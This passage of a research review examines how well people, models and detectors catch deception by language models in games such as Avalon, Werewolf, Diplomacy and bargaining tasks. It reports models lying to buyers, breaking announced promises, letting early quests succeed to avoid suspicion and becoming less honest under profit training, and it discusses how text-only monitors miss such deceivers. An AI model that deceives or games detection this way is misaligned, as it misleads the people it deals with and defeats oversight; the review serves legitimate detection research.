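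of them to have an 80% chance of showing it. Since only 16 in 28 games have a mixed pair, that means roughly 340 games in total. With four people in each, the organisers would have to fill about 1,360 places, though the same people could play more than once.

The comparison needs the same controls as any human baseline, such as equal limits on message length. People should also get a bonus for winning, and the model should play under more than one prompt. Several detectors from different developers should read each game, because GPT-4-Turbo may have particular trouble with text from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

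Finally, each detector should read every game three times: with only the chat, with only the moves, and with both. Mafia has few moves besides votes, so the same people and models would also need to play Avalon. If $D$ is negative for chat and positive for quest results, a monitor that reads only what models write will miss deceivers it would have caught from their actions.

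## Reading detection from offers and choices in bargaining games

Bargaining games don't include a vote on who lied, so researchers have to infer from purchases, refusals and counter-offers whether a player believed a claim. This works only if believing the claim would change what the player should do, which isn't true of every game researchers have used.

The claims are usually cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as messages that are free to send, bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. Cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides want similar things or the speaker has a reputation to protect. Otherwise, a player who acts on it is being credulous.

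### When paying is a mistake

Suppose that one item in three is good. A good item is worth 100 to the buyer, a bad one is worth 0, and the price is 50. The seller calls every item "good", so the buyer learns nothing from the claim, and the expected value stays at 33. A buyer who pays 50 has been deceived. Over 30 purchases, this buyer would spend 1,500 and receive, on average, ten good items worth 1,000 in total.

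A seller who sometimes admits that an item is bad deserves more trust. If the seller calls every good item good, and also a share $q$ of the bad ones, then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{seller says "good"})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+(2/3)\,q}=\frac{1}{1+2q}.$$

| Share of bad items that the seller calls good | Chance that an item called good is good | Average value of an item called good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 |
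| 25% | 67% | 67 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 100% | 33% | 33 |

At a price of 50, the buyer breaks even when the seller lies about half the bad items. For any chance $p$ of a good item, value $v$ and price $c$, Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, give the break-even share as

$$s=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{v}{c}-1\right),$$

which is 0.5 here. If $s$ is 1 or more, the buyer should pay whatever the seller says. At a price of 30, for example, an item of unknown quality is already worth more than it costs, so a purchase is no evidence of credulity.

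When a seller calls every item "good", the buyer can't tell which claims are false, only that the claims are uninformative. If the seller's messages vary, a tester can calculate something closer to a detection rate. Among bad items that the seller called good, recall is the share the buyer refuses. Among all items that the seller called good and the buyer refused, precision is the share that were bad.

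### People buying from a model

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) includes a game of this kind in a benchmark of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The seller sees each item's quality and sends a message. The buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price and then learns the item's quality. In a single round with these payoffs, the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which messages carry no information. But the game lasts 20 rounds, so a seller may gain by being honest often enough to keep the buyer's trust.

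The researchers recruited 3,405 people through Mechanical Turk, and all of them played against Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one version of the game, a product costs \$100, has a one-in-three chance of being good, and is worth \$120 if good and nothing if bad. A buyer who trusts the seller therefore loses money on average if the seller calls more than a tenth of the bad products good.

People earned more as buyers than any of the 13 models did. On the benchmark's scale, they gained 54.8 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the same role, with a margin of error of 8.9. The best model buyer, Mistral Large, gained 28.3 more. This is some evidence that people are better than these models at deciding which claims to act on, but people bought only from Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the models bought from many sellers. The statistical adjustment assumes that a given seller helps or hurts every buyer equally,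 although Shapira and colleagues found that results depend on who plays whom. People may have done well partly because Gemini 1.5 Flash was unusually honest as a seller or unusually bad at lying.

Earnings also don't show how much buyers distrusted the model's claims, because a buyer can earn more either by accepting true recommendations or by refusing false ones. The benchmark's "fairness" score is the share of bad items that buyers didn't buy, but it includes items the seller admitted were bad. Measuring detection requires knowing how often people bought after the seller called an item good, separately for good and bad items. Shapira and colleagues don't report these rates, but they could be calculated from the game records.

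The purchases also can't show whether people distrust machines, because the interface gave the other player a name such as Alice and didn't tell participants that it was a language model (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*). The paper's 3,180 human purchase decisions come from only 159 games of 20 rounds each.

In 32 of 36 comparisons in the same paper, models that had not yet had alignment training (the stage that makes them behave like helpful assistants) predicted people's purchases better than their aligned versions did. A chatbot simulating a human buyer is therefore a doubtful substitute for a human baseline.

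### A seller that lies on a schedule

Galat and Rizoiu ran a more controlled test, with 7,391 games in a GLEE competition. Their sellers recommended every good item and either 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the bad ones, with the rate assigned at random for each game. The sellers followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model during play. The buyers were a changing pool of AI agents and people, and the results don't separate the two. The experiment therefore measures how a mixed group responds to dishonesty, not how well anyone detects deception by a language model.

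In games where an average item was worth at least its price, a seller who recommended everything sold in 81% of rounds, compared with 61% for an honest seller. Buyers facing the seller who recommended everything should have bought every time, so if anything they were too suspicious rather than gullible.

Detection is easier to judge in the games where an average item was worth less than its price, because a buyer who had worked out that the seller recommended everything would have stopped buying. Yet sales were only 6.7 percentage points lower than for an honest seller. Unless these buyers also bought very little from honest sellers, many of them kept buying because of uninformative recommendations.

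Buyers became more cautious with experience. Across all the games, when they faced the seller who recommended everything, they bought 78% of the time in the first round but about 46% by the sixth, the same as for the honest seller. Buyers didn't necessarily do equally well with both sellers, because the honest seller recommended only good items, while purchases from the other seller included bad ones.

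The wording of the messages mattered little. Sellers that answered only "Yes" or "No" sold as much as sellers that used a standard text. More persuasive wording reduced sales by 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from a 9.2-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. Buyers may have paid more attention to the seller's record than to its style. However, a language model that adapts its messages to the buyer could have more influence than prewritten text.

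In GLEE's own games, free text did seem to matter. When the same buyer stayed for all 20 rounds and the seller knew how much the buyer valued a good item, allowing free text instead of a simple signal reduced the share of good items sold by 13.6 points and the share of bad items refused by 12.7 points. Text may have made it harder to judge the seller, or sellers may have lied more when they could write freely. Galat and Rizoiu could separate these effects because they controlled how often the seller lied.

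### The uninformed side gets the better price

In bargaining, credulity can show up in the price as well as in what the two sides say. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured both in games between language models. The ten products in the main experiment were cheap goods such as rice, bananas and soap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum price was between \$1.20 and \$2.10, and the buyer's maximum was between \$2.10 and \$3.00, so a deal could always benefit both.

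In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously submitted a price and a message. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. Depending on the game, both sides, one side or neither knew the other's limit. A side that didn't know the limit knew the range it came from. Each of five models played 320 games against itself.

GPT-5.2 then judged the transcripts, knowing both limits. It scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against one's own interest, and gave a 2 for withholding information without lying. Credulity ran from 0 for ignoring the other side's claims to 4 for complete trust, with 2 for evaluating claims critically. These are the results when only one side knew the other's limit:

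| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Uninformed seller's share of the gain | Honesty of the informed seller / buyer | Credulity of the uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
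| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

The "gain" is the gap between the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum. Theory predicts that the informed side can take most of it, for example by making a final offer just inside the other's limit. But the uninformed side won more than half with every model, even though its opponent was often misleading and the judge considered the uninformed side slightly too trusting. Miceli-Barone and colleagues write at one point that credulous concessions explain the prices, but that can't be right if the supposedly credulous side got the larger share.

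They also suggest, more convincingly, that the informed side moved towards an ambitious opening offer from the uninformed side. Suppose that the rice seller's minimum is \$1.80. A buyer who knows this has little reason to bid less, but one who doesn't may open at \$1.20 and get a lower price if the seller gives way. The rules may also matter, because it is hard to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer when both sides name a price at once.

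None of this shows that the uninformed models detected the lies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest credulity score of the five buyers and also got the best price. It may have believed the seller's claims and haggled hard anyway. To measure credulity from prices, a tester would have to hold the seller's offers fixed while varying whether the accompanying claim is false, true or absent, and see how much the buyer's next bid changes.

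The judge's scores are a more direct measure, but the judge knew which claims were false and the player didn't, so it may have scored reasonable trust as credulity. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the models under test. Since each model only played itself, the scores don't show which model would fool another.

It is just as hard to tell from people's deals in GLEE's bargaining game whether they detected deception. The two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with each round. When a model made the first offer to a person, the correlation between that offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63, compared with 0.18 when a person made the first offer to a model. Shapira and colleagues take this as a sign that opening offers influence people more than models. But a first offer that is accepted sets the final payoff, so the correlation would be high even if people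 accepted only because they were in a hurry. Both sides also know the sum, so accepting a poor share isn't evidence that a person believed a lie about it.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit. Its honesty scores fell and its prices improved. With one training method, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's maximum. The buyer had access to its own maximum and could have refused any higher price without any information about the seller, so its failure was not a failure to detect a lie.

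### Broken promises over repeated rounds

In a repeated game, players can compare what others promised with what they did. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language models play ten rounds of several games. In each round, the models planned privately, announced their moves one after another, and then chose their actual moves. They then saw everyone's moves and rated their trust in each other player from 1 to 5. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

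The largest losses came in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally but each choose a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone earns 3 points if all choose the cheap meal and 2 if all choose the expensive one, but each player does better individually by choosing the expensive meal. A lone Llama player earned 0.82 points per round among four GPT players, who earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude players, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claude players earned 2.62 each. These gaps lasted all ten rounds.

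Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments. If so, it kept believing them despite seeing the broken promises after every round. But their all-Llama games suggest another explanation. In those games, the players usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so Llama ordered cheaply even when the others said they wouldn't. It may have been doing the same in the mixed games, whether or not it believed the other players.

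GPT and Claude show the opposite problem, in which trust changes but choices do not. When they played together, both at first announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were announcing their expensive orders truthfully, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4. Their orders and earnings stayed the same because the expensive meal was the better choice whatever the others did. The trust ratings are therefore better evidence of belief than the orders are. However, they are collected after the orders are revealed, so they reflect memory of past lies rather than the ability to recognise a new one.

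*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, found that nine models departed from announced moves in 56.6% of one-round scenarios. The researchers assigned the announcements and tested one model at a time, so no other player could respond to a broken promise. The study measured willingness to deceive and did not test detection.

### Winning at So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker is a four-player game from 1950 in which players form alliances but must eventually betray someone to win. According to a self-published 2026 report, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, people won 535 of 605 games (88.4%) in which one person faced three language models. A player with no advantage would win 25%. Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the most complex games between models but only 3.7% of games against people. The report's main conclusion is that AI deception works on other AIs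 but not on people.

The report's own analysis supports a "divide-and-conquer" explanation, in which the person could let the models weaken one another and then finish them off. When a model had the chance to eliminate someone's pieces, it chose another model 86% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from choosing at random among two models and one person. The report expressly says that superior detection of deception was not the main cause.

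The human players also had little chance to detect the trick that made Gemini look so deceptive. Gemini had offered to hold other players' pieces in an "alliance bank", then kept them, but that phrase appeared only seven times in the games with people. For other deceptive language, the report counted phrases such as "as promised", which made up 1,000 of the 1,245 examples. A model can say "as promised" when it has kept its word, so the count doesn't show how often anyone lied or how often a person noticed.

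Only about 10% of sessions ended in a completed game. The report argues that losing wasn't why people quit, since the human had already been eliminated in only 0.7% of abandoned games, but a player can be in a hopeless position well before elimination. No game had four human players, so there is no human baseline for the 88.4%.

### Human liars and machine liars

No bargaining study here gives detection rates for human and machine liars under the same conditions. In GLEE, people bought only from a model, so there are no human sellers to compare it with. The haggling and repeated-game studies had no human players, and Galat and Rizoiu's seller was a program with fixed rules.

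GLEE allows a partial comparison with a machine as the detector, because Gemini 1.5 Flash bought from both human sellers and other models. Human sellers gained 20.5 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash did as a seller, while the best model seller gained 6.3 more. Since a seller earns money only by making sales, people evidently persuaded the buyer more often, but they may have done this by lying well or by being honest enough to earn its trust. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also the weakest buyer of the 13 models. Testing whether it was worse at catching lies from people than from models would require comparing how often it refused bad items that each group had called good.

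The closest comparison with people as judges comes from a study of advice rather than bargaining. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, and then answered again. In the fourth experiment, people relied on language-model advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. This suggests that a model could be harder to resist than a person, but the figures include advisers who were telling the truth, so they don't measure how often people were deceived.

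Jones and colleagues also found that people needed feedback to learn which models to trust. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. If the same pattern holds in bargaining, a buyer who learns to distrust a lying seller in GLEE, where buyers find out the quality of every item, could still believe one when haggling over rice, where buyers may never learn the seller's true minimum.

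## Questioning and cross-checking a suspect during play

A player can compare a suspect's words with their interests and moves, look for giveaways in the wording, ask questions, or think back to earlier games. Researchers have tested most of these methods on transcripts, so there is more evidence about what could expose a deceiver than about what does during play.

### Checking who gains from an offer

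In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues built CTRL-D, a detector for Diplomacy messages in which one player asks another for particular orders. It translates the message into a list of orders. It then uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do if everyone submits a given set of orders, to compare what would happen if the players kept or broke the deal.

Let player $i$ be the recipient and player $j$ the proposer. The proposer asks for orders $\hat a_i$ and promises orders $\hat a_j$. The recipient had been planning $a_i$, and the proposer may secretly be planning $a_j$. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the values to each player, the detector calculates

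$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j),\\
\text{switch}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j),\\
\text{edge}&=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j).
\end{aligned}$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by agreeing if the proposer keeps the promise, and switch is what they lose if the proposer breaks it. Edge is what the proposer gains from the recipient's cooperation when intending to break the promise. The detector has no access to the recipient's plans, so it uses orders that Cicero would be likely to choose.

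In one real lie, Austria promised another player support into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria, and then didn't provide it. Suppose, with invented values, that the recipient's position is worth 0.20 if both keep the deal, 0.15 if the recipient sticks to its own plan while Austria does as promised, and 0.08 if only the recipient keeps the deal. Bait is then 0.05, which makes the offer tempting, and switch is 0.12, which makes accepting it risky. If Austria's position when it breaks the deal is worth 0.22 with the recipient's help and 0.16 without it, edge is 0.06, so Austria gains from the recipient's trust.

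A small neural network combines the three numbers with a numerical representation of the message's text and classifies the message as deceptive or not. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on fewer than 2,000 messages from the twelve human games that Peskov and colleagues collected, and tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which were lies.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
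| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% | 0.38 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected orders | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.46 |
| Peskov and colleagues' classifier | 26.3% | 17.1% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the message with predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% | 0.09 |

CTRL-D flagged about 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. With so few flags, the 95% interval for its precision runs from 76% to 99%, but even the low end is far above the 8% expected from flagging messages at random. Llama, when asked directly, flagged 455 messages, of which 43 were lies. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 36. Llama often treated any difference between a proposal and the orders Cicero predicted as a sign of deception. A larger or more recent model might do much better.

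The training and test messages apparently come from the same twelve games, so CTRL-D could have benefited from learning how particular players write. Its results on Meta's separate collection of games are therefore more convincing. It flagged 1.4% of messages there, and human reviewers judged 73% of those deceptive, compared with 28% for Llama's comparison method. The reviewers checked promises against final orders, so some messages they judged deceptive may have been honest promises from players who later changed their minds.

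Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed in the human games, 41 contained no proposed orders that the software could extract. It has little ability to detect lies without such orders, such as a false excuse or a vague promise of friendship. If all 19 lies it caught contained extractable orders, it caught 19 of the 39 lies of that kind, or about half.

Its one false alarm was about an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but kept its word. The three numbers measure the temptation to lie, so they can't distinguish an ally who resists temptation from one who is about to give in.

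Wongkamjan and colleagues haven't tested CTRL-D during play. Twenty warnings in 1,000 messages seems few enough for a player to take each one seriously, but a player who relies on them would still believe most lies.

A deceiver can also make its moves look innocent. The Avalon detector GRAIL relied mainly on quest results, which are weak evidence about an evil player who lets the early quests succeed. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon and varied how long they could reason before acting. Evil players let early quests succeed in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning settings, compared with 27 of 76 at a low setting. A detector that treats every successful quest as evidence of innocence will trust these players most just before they sabotage a quest.

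### Signs in the wording

Cross-checking a suspect's claims doesn't help much if the suspect makes few factual ones. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* reports on 1,100 Among Us games between copies of Llama 3.2. Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, such as a player saying they were near Storage but didn't really see what happened. It classified only 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment, and couldn't classify the rest.

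Equivocation had no measurable relationship with winning. It also isn't a useful sign of guilt, because it was by far the most common label even for crewmates, who have much less to hide. The label may mostly reflect how Llama 3.2 talks. Gemini agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because one label covers 91% of the data.

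The researchers also found more equivocation in games with more ejections (correlation about 0.57) and suggest that impostors become evasive under pressure. But games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind, which could also explain the correlation. A better test would compare the share of a player's statements that are evasive before and after an accusation.

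Impostors made factual claims, such as explanations and denials, in 1.7% of their statements, compared with 0.5% for crewmates. Such a claim is therefore some evidence that the speaker is an impostor, but a detector would rarely encounter one.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* tests many more signs in Werewolf, using 150 games played in Chinese by 12 models. Its main comparison is between 1,394 statements by werewolves and 1,791 by villagers, excluding players with special roles. The researchers counted words from 12 categories and adjusted for each statement's length and the model that wrote it.

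The last column below gives the chance of picking the werewolf's statement from a random pair, one by a werewolf and one by a villager, using each sign alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures come from the study's unadjusted effect sizes.

| Type of word | Werewolves' use, in hits per 100 words | Correct choices from a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.07 more | 52% |
| Uncertainty | 0.07 more | 51% |
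| References to others | 0.15 more | 55% |
| Emotional emphasis | 0.14 more | 57% |
| Aggression | 0.12 fewer | 56% |

Werewolves used more words for both certainty and uncertainty, so the common advice to watch for hesitation or overconfidence would hardly help. Emotional emphasis looks like the best sign almost entirely because of one word, *tai*, the Chinese for "too". Without it, the difference in emotional emphasis falls from 0.14 to 0.002. The word doesn't always express emotion, as when one werewolf used it to argue that two matching reports were "too much of a coincidence".

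Human judgements of whole statements were more informative. Three people who didn't know the speakers' roles rated 392 statements on scales from 0 to 3. Werewolves scored 0.42 points higher for over-explaining their innocence and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as reliable or fair. They also scored higher for emotion and for talking about themselves, but not for making confident claims with little basis.

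These differences are averages over 12 models, adjusted for each model's usual style, so they can't be due to a few models that are defensive in every role. Some models may not over-explain when they are werewolves. Methods that learn from individual words seem to transfer especially badly to other models. A word classifier was 95.9% accurate on the model it was trained on, though this figure is inflated because the test reused the training text. Its accuracy on other models was 52.7%, little better than guessing.

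Some classifiers also confuse a player's role with deception. One separated the werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but another using the same method separated ordinary villagers from innocent players with special roles, such as the seer, with 90% accuracy. Seers talk about inspections as part of their role, and werewolves often talk about them because they are pretending to be seers. A classifier may therefore score well on werewolves by detecting what players talk about rather than whether they are lying.

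Five language models judged single statements without knowing who wrote them, after seeing two labelled examples of werewolf talk and two of villager talk from the same model. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was more accurate than relying on any single type of word, and it suggests that knowing how a particular model talks in each role could help a detector. However, the judges were recognising werewolves, not necessarily lies.

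### Training a detector on generated games

A detector can try to work out what a suspect wants others to believe, rather than look for particular words. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for training this kind of reasoning, with 5,000 statements from 250 five-player games of Avalon. Each game has two evil players and no Merlin. A program fixed the votes and quest results in advance, and language models wrote the dialogue to match. The dataset assigns each speaker a skill level and one of 37 tactics, such as half-truths, false consensus or reverse accusations.

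One good player in each game is the Investigator. GPT-5.4 wrote the Investigator's reasoning without seeing anyone's role. For every other player, it considered why a good player or an evil player might behave that way, rated its suspicion on a five-level scale, and described what the player seemed to believe. For strong suspects, it added what the player wanted the Investigator to believe. In one example, a two-player quest fails and one of the two deflects an accusation. The Investigator infers that this player is counting on the ambiguity to delay the accusation.

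Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to imitate this reasoning and rewarded it for suspecting the right players. One version also learned to label each speaker's tactic. They tested the trained models on 25 generated games kept out of training and on 20 games between people.

| Detector | Generated games: exactly the two evil players | Human games: exactly the two evil players | Human games: F-score over all rounds |
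|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic version, untrained | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Tactic version, trained | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Reasoning only, untrained | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Reasoning only, trained (average of three runs) | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Naming two players at random | 17% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Accusing everyone | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |

(The trained rows show the most successful training method. The last two rows are calculated from the number of suspects, four in the generated games and five in the human ones.)

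The trained tactic version identified both evil players in 18 of the 25 generated games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 16. The gain of six games, or 24 percentage points, is promising, but the margin of error on the difference is about 26 points, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The prompt also mattered a great deal, since the same untrained model scored 24% with one prompt and 48% with the other.

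The gains in human games are much less convincing, because the trained detectors may only have accused more players. Saad and colleagues emphasise that every trained detector had a higher F-score across all rounds than the untrained model, but they report that the improvement came mainly from higher recall. Accusing all five players every time would score 0.57, about the same as the trained detectors. It is also unclear from the final verdicts whether training helped, since exact identification rose from four games to seven with the tactic prompt but stayed the same, on average, with the other prompt.

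The weaker results aren't surprising. In the generated games, only evil players can use some tactics, and the speakers write what they are instructed to write. A detector can therefore learn how a language model phrases a "strategic omission" without learning how people leave things out. The human games also included Merlin and Percival, who is a good player with a clue to Merlin's identity. Both have honest reasons to be guarded, and the detector's training data included neither role. Ye and colleagues trained Werewolf models on experts' games, and those models judged human players almost as well as the experts did, so real games may be better training data for detectors.

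### Questions and what they give away

A direct question can turn a vague statement into one that others can check. "I was near Storage" is hard to disprove, but a witness may contradict the answer to "Which room were you in when Green found the body?" If the suspect refuses to be specific, the group can hold that against them.

It isn't known how much questioning suspects helps during play, because no published experiment appears to have compared otherwise identical games with and without it. Visitors to the Italian science festival questioned both GPT-4.1 agents and found the deceiver only 57% of the time, but nobody tested how well they would have done without questions. In Werewolf, villagers' real votes became less accurate when they were given the strategy guide that recommended probing suspects with trial votes.

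The experiment would be fairly easy with agents like those in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which play Werewolf by choosing from explicit moves, including challenging another player about a statement and answering a question. A tester could remove the challenge move from half the games and see whether players got worse at telling werewolves from villagers. A running suspicion score, like the one Agarwal and colleagues used in WOLF, would show whether players' opinions changed after an answer.

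Some evidence from outside live games suggests that questions can expose a lying model. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) cites earlier work in which certain answers to follow-up questions were strongly correlated with an earlier lie. That method did not need access to the model's internal workings. *Did you lie?* (2026) used such access to train a detector on the internal activity behind models' yes-or-no answers when asked whether they had just lied. The detector's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on truths) was 0.82 across models. Asking whether the model had been honest gave 0.79, as did asking whether it had been truthful.

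A player hears only the yes-or-no answer, which a deceiver can choose freely. The FIBS dataset from Hollinsworth and colleagues also contains 13 kinds of follow-up questions, including ones about sources, consistency and specific details. But a third of the answers are template text, so the dataset is not a record of how suspects respond to questioning.

Suspects also learn from the questions they are asked. Suppose a crewmate saw Red leave Electrical shortly before Green found a body there. If the crewmate asks, "Red, why were you in Electrical?", Red learns that there is a witness, admits being there and invents a task. If the crewmate asks only where Red was, Red has to answer without knowing what anyone saw, and a lie may contradict the witness. Even then, Red can tell that someone is suspicious, and Red's partner also hears the question and can prepare a matching story.

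Private talks in Diplomacy reduce this problem. A player can ask Austria and Italy the same question separately and compare their answers. Neither hears the other's reply, although they can discuss their answers afterwards.

A researcher with a saved transcript has a further advantage, because every question can go to a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the previous ones. Suppose, with invented rates, that a guilty model contradicts itself in 20% of answers to a question and an innocent one in 5%. A single answer exposes the guilty model one time in five. If the researcher asks ten fresh copies and accuses the model after at least two contradictions, the chance of catching a guilty model is

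$$1-0.8^{10}-10\times0.2\times0.8^{9}\approx62\%,$$

and the chance of wrongly accusing an innocent one is about 9%.

A live player can't put the same question to fresh copies of the suspect. The suspect remembers the question and can repeat its earlier answer, so asking ten times might reveal little more than asking once. Rewording the question helps only until the suspect notices the purpose, and each new version gives it another hint. A detection method that needs fresh copies may be useful to a company that runs the model, but its score doesn't estimate what a player could achieve. Using the method to compare human and machine deceivers would also be unfair, because a person can't be reset.

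### Remembering earlier games

Players who meet repeatedly can learn each other's habits. People who had already faced Cicero seemed slightly better than newcomers at recognising it as a machine, though this is different from catching it in a lie. Ellawela uses Avalon games to test whether memory helps language models find the evil players.

After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes on how the others had played. They received these notes in later games, along with their three latest assessments of their own play. In one series, five agents played 50 games, with random roles each time. From game 21 on, the two agents with the best reputations received 46% more places on quest teams than the two with the worst.

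Ellawela presents this as a sign that models develop social reasoning. It also looks like a mistake. All five agents were copies of the same model, so none was naturally more honest than the others, and a good reputation said nothing about an agent's role in the next game. The agents also wrote their notes after the roles were revealed. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. An agent could therefore earn a good reputation largely by drawing good roles. (The two trusted agents may also have drawn more good roles in the later games, which would have justified some of their extra places.)

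Some agents noticed the problem. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil.

Memory may still have helped the good players overall. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, with five to ten players in each. Evil won 40 of the games with memory (67%) and 48 of those without (80%). The difference is 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could be due to chance. Games in the same series also share memories, so they aren't independent, and evil players can use what they remember too. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that memory improved detection, because evil can also win by identifying Merlin.

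A record of past lies might be more useful than a general impression of a player. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 20 copies of GPT-5-mini manage resources and can attack each other. In some conditions, each agent sees a summary of how truthful its neighbours have been. A record like this could help predict who will lie next in a game like Diplomacy, where players have similar reasons to lie every time. It may help less in a hidden-role game, where a player who lies only when evil can have a perfect record until it first draws an evil role.
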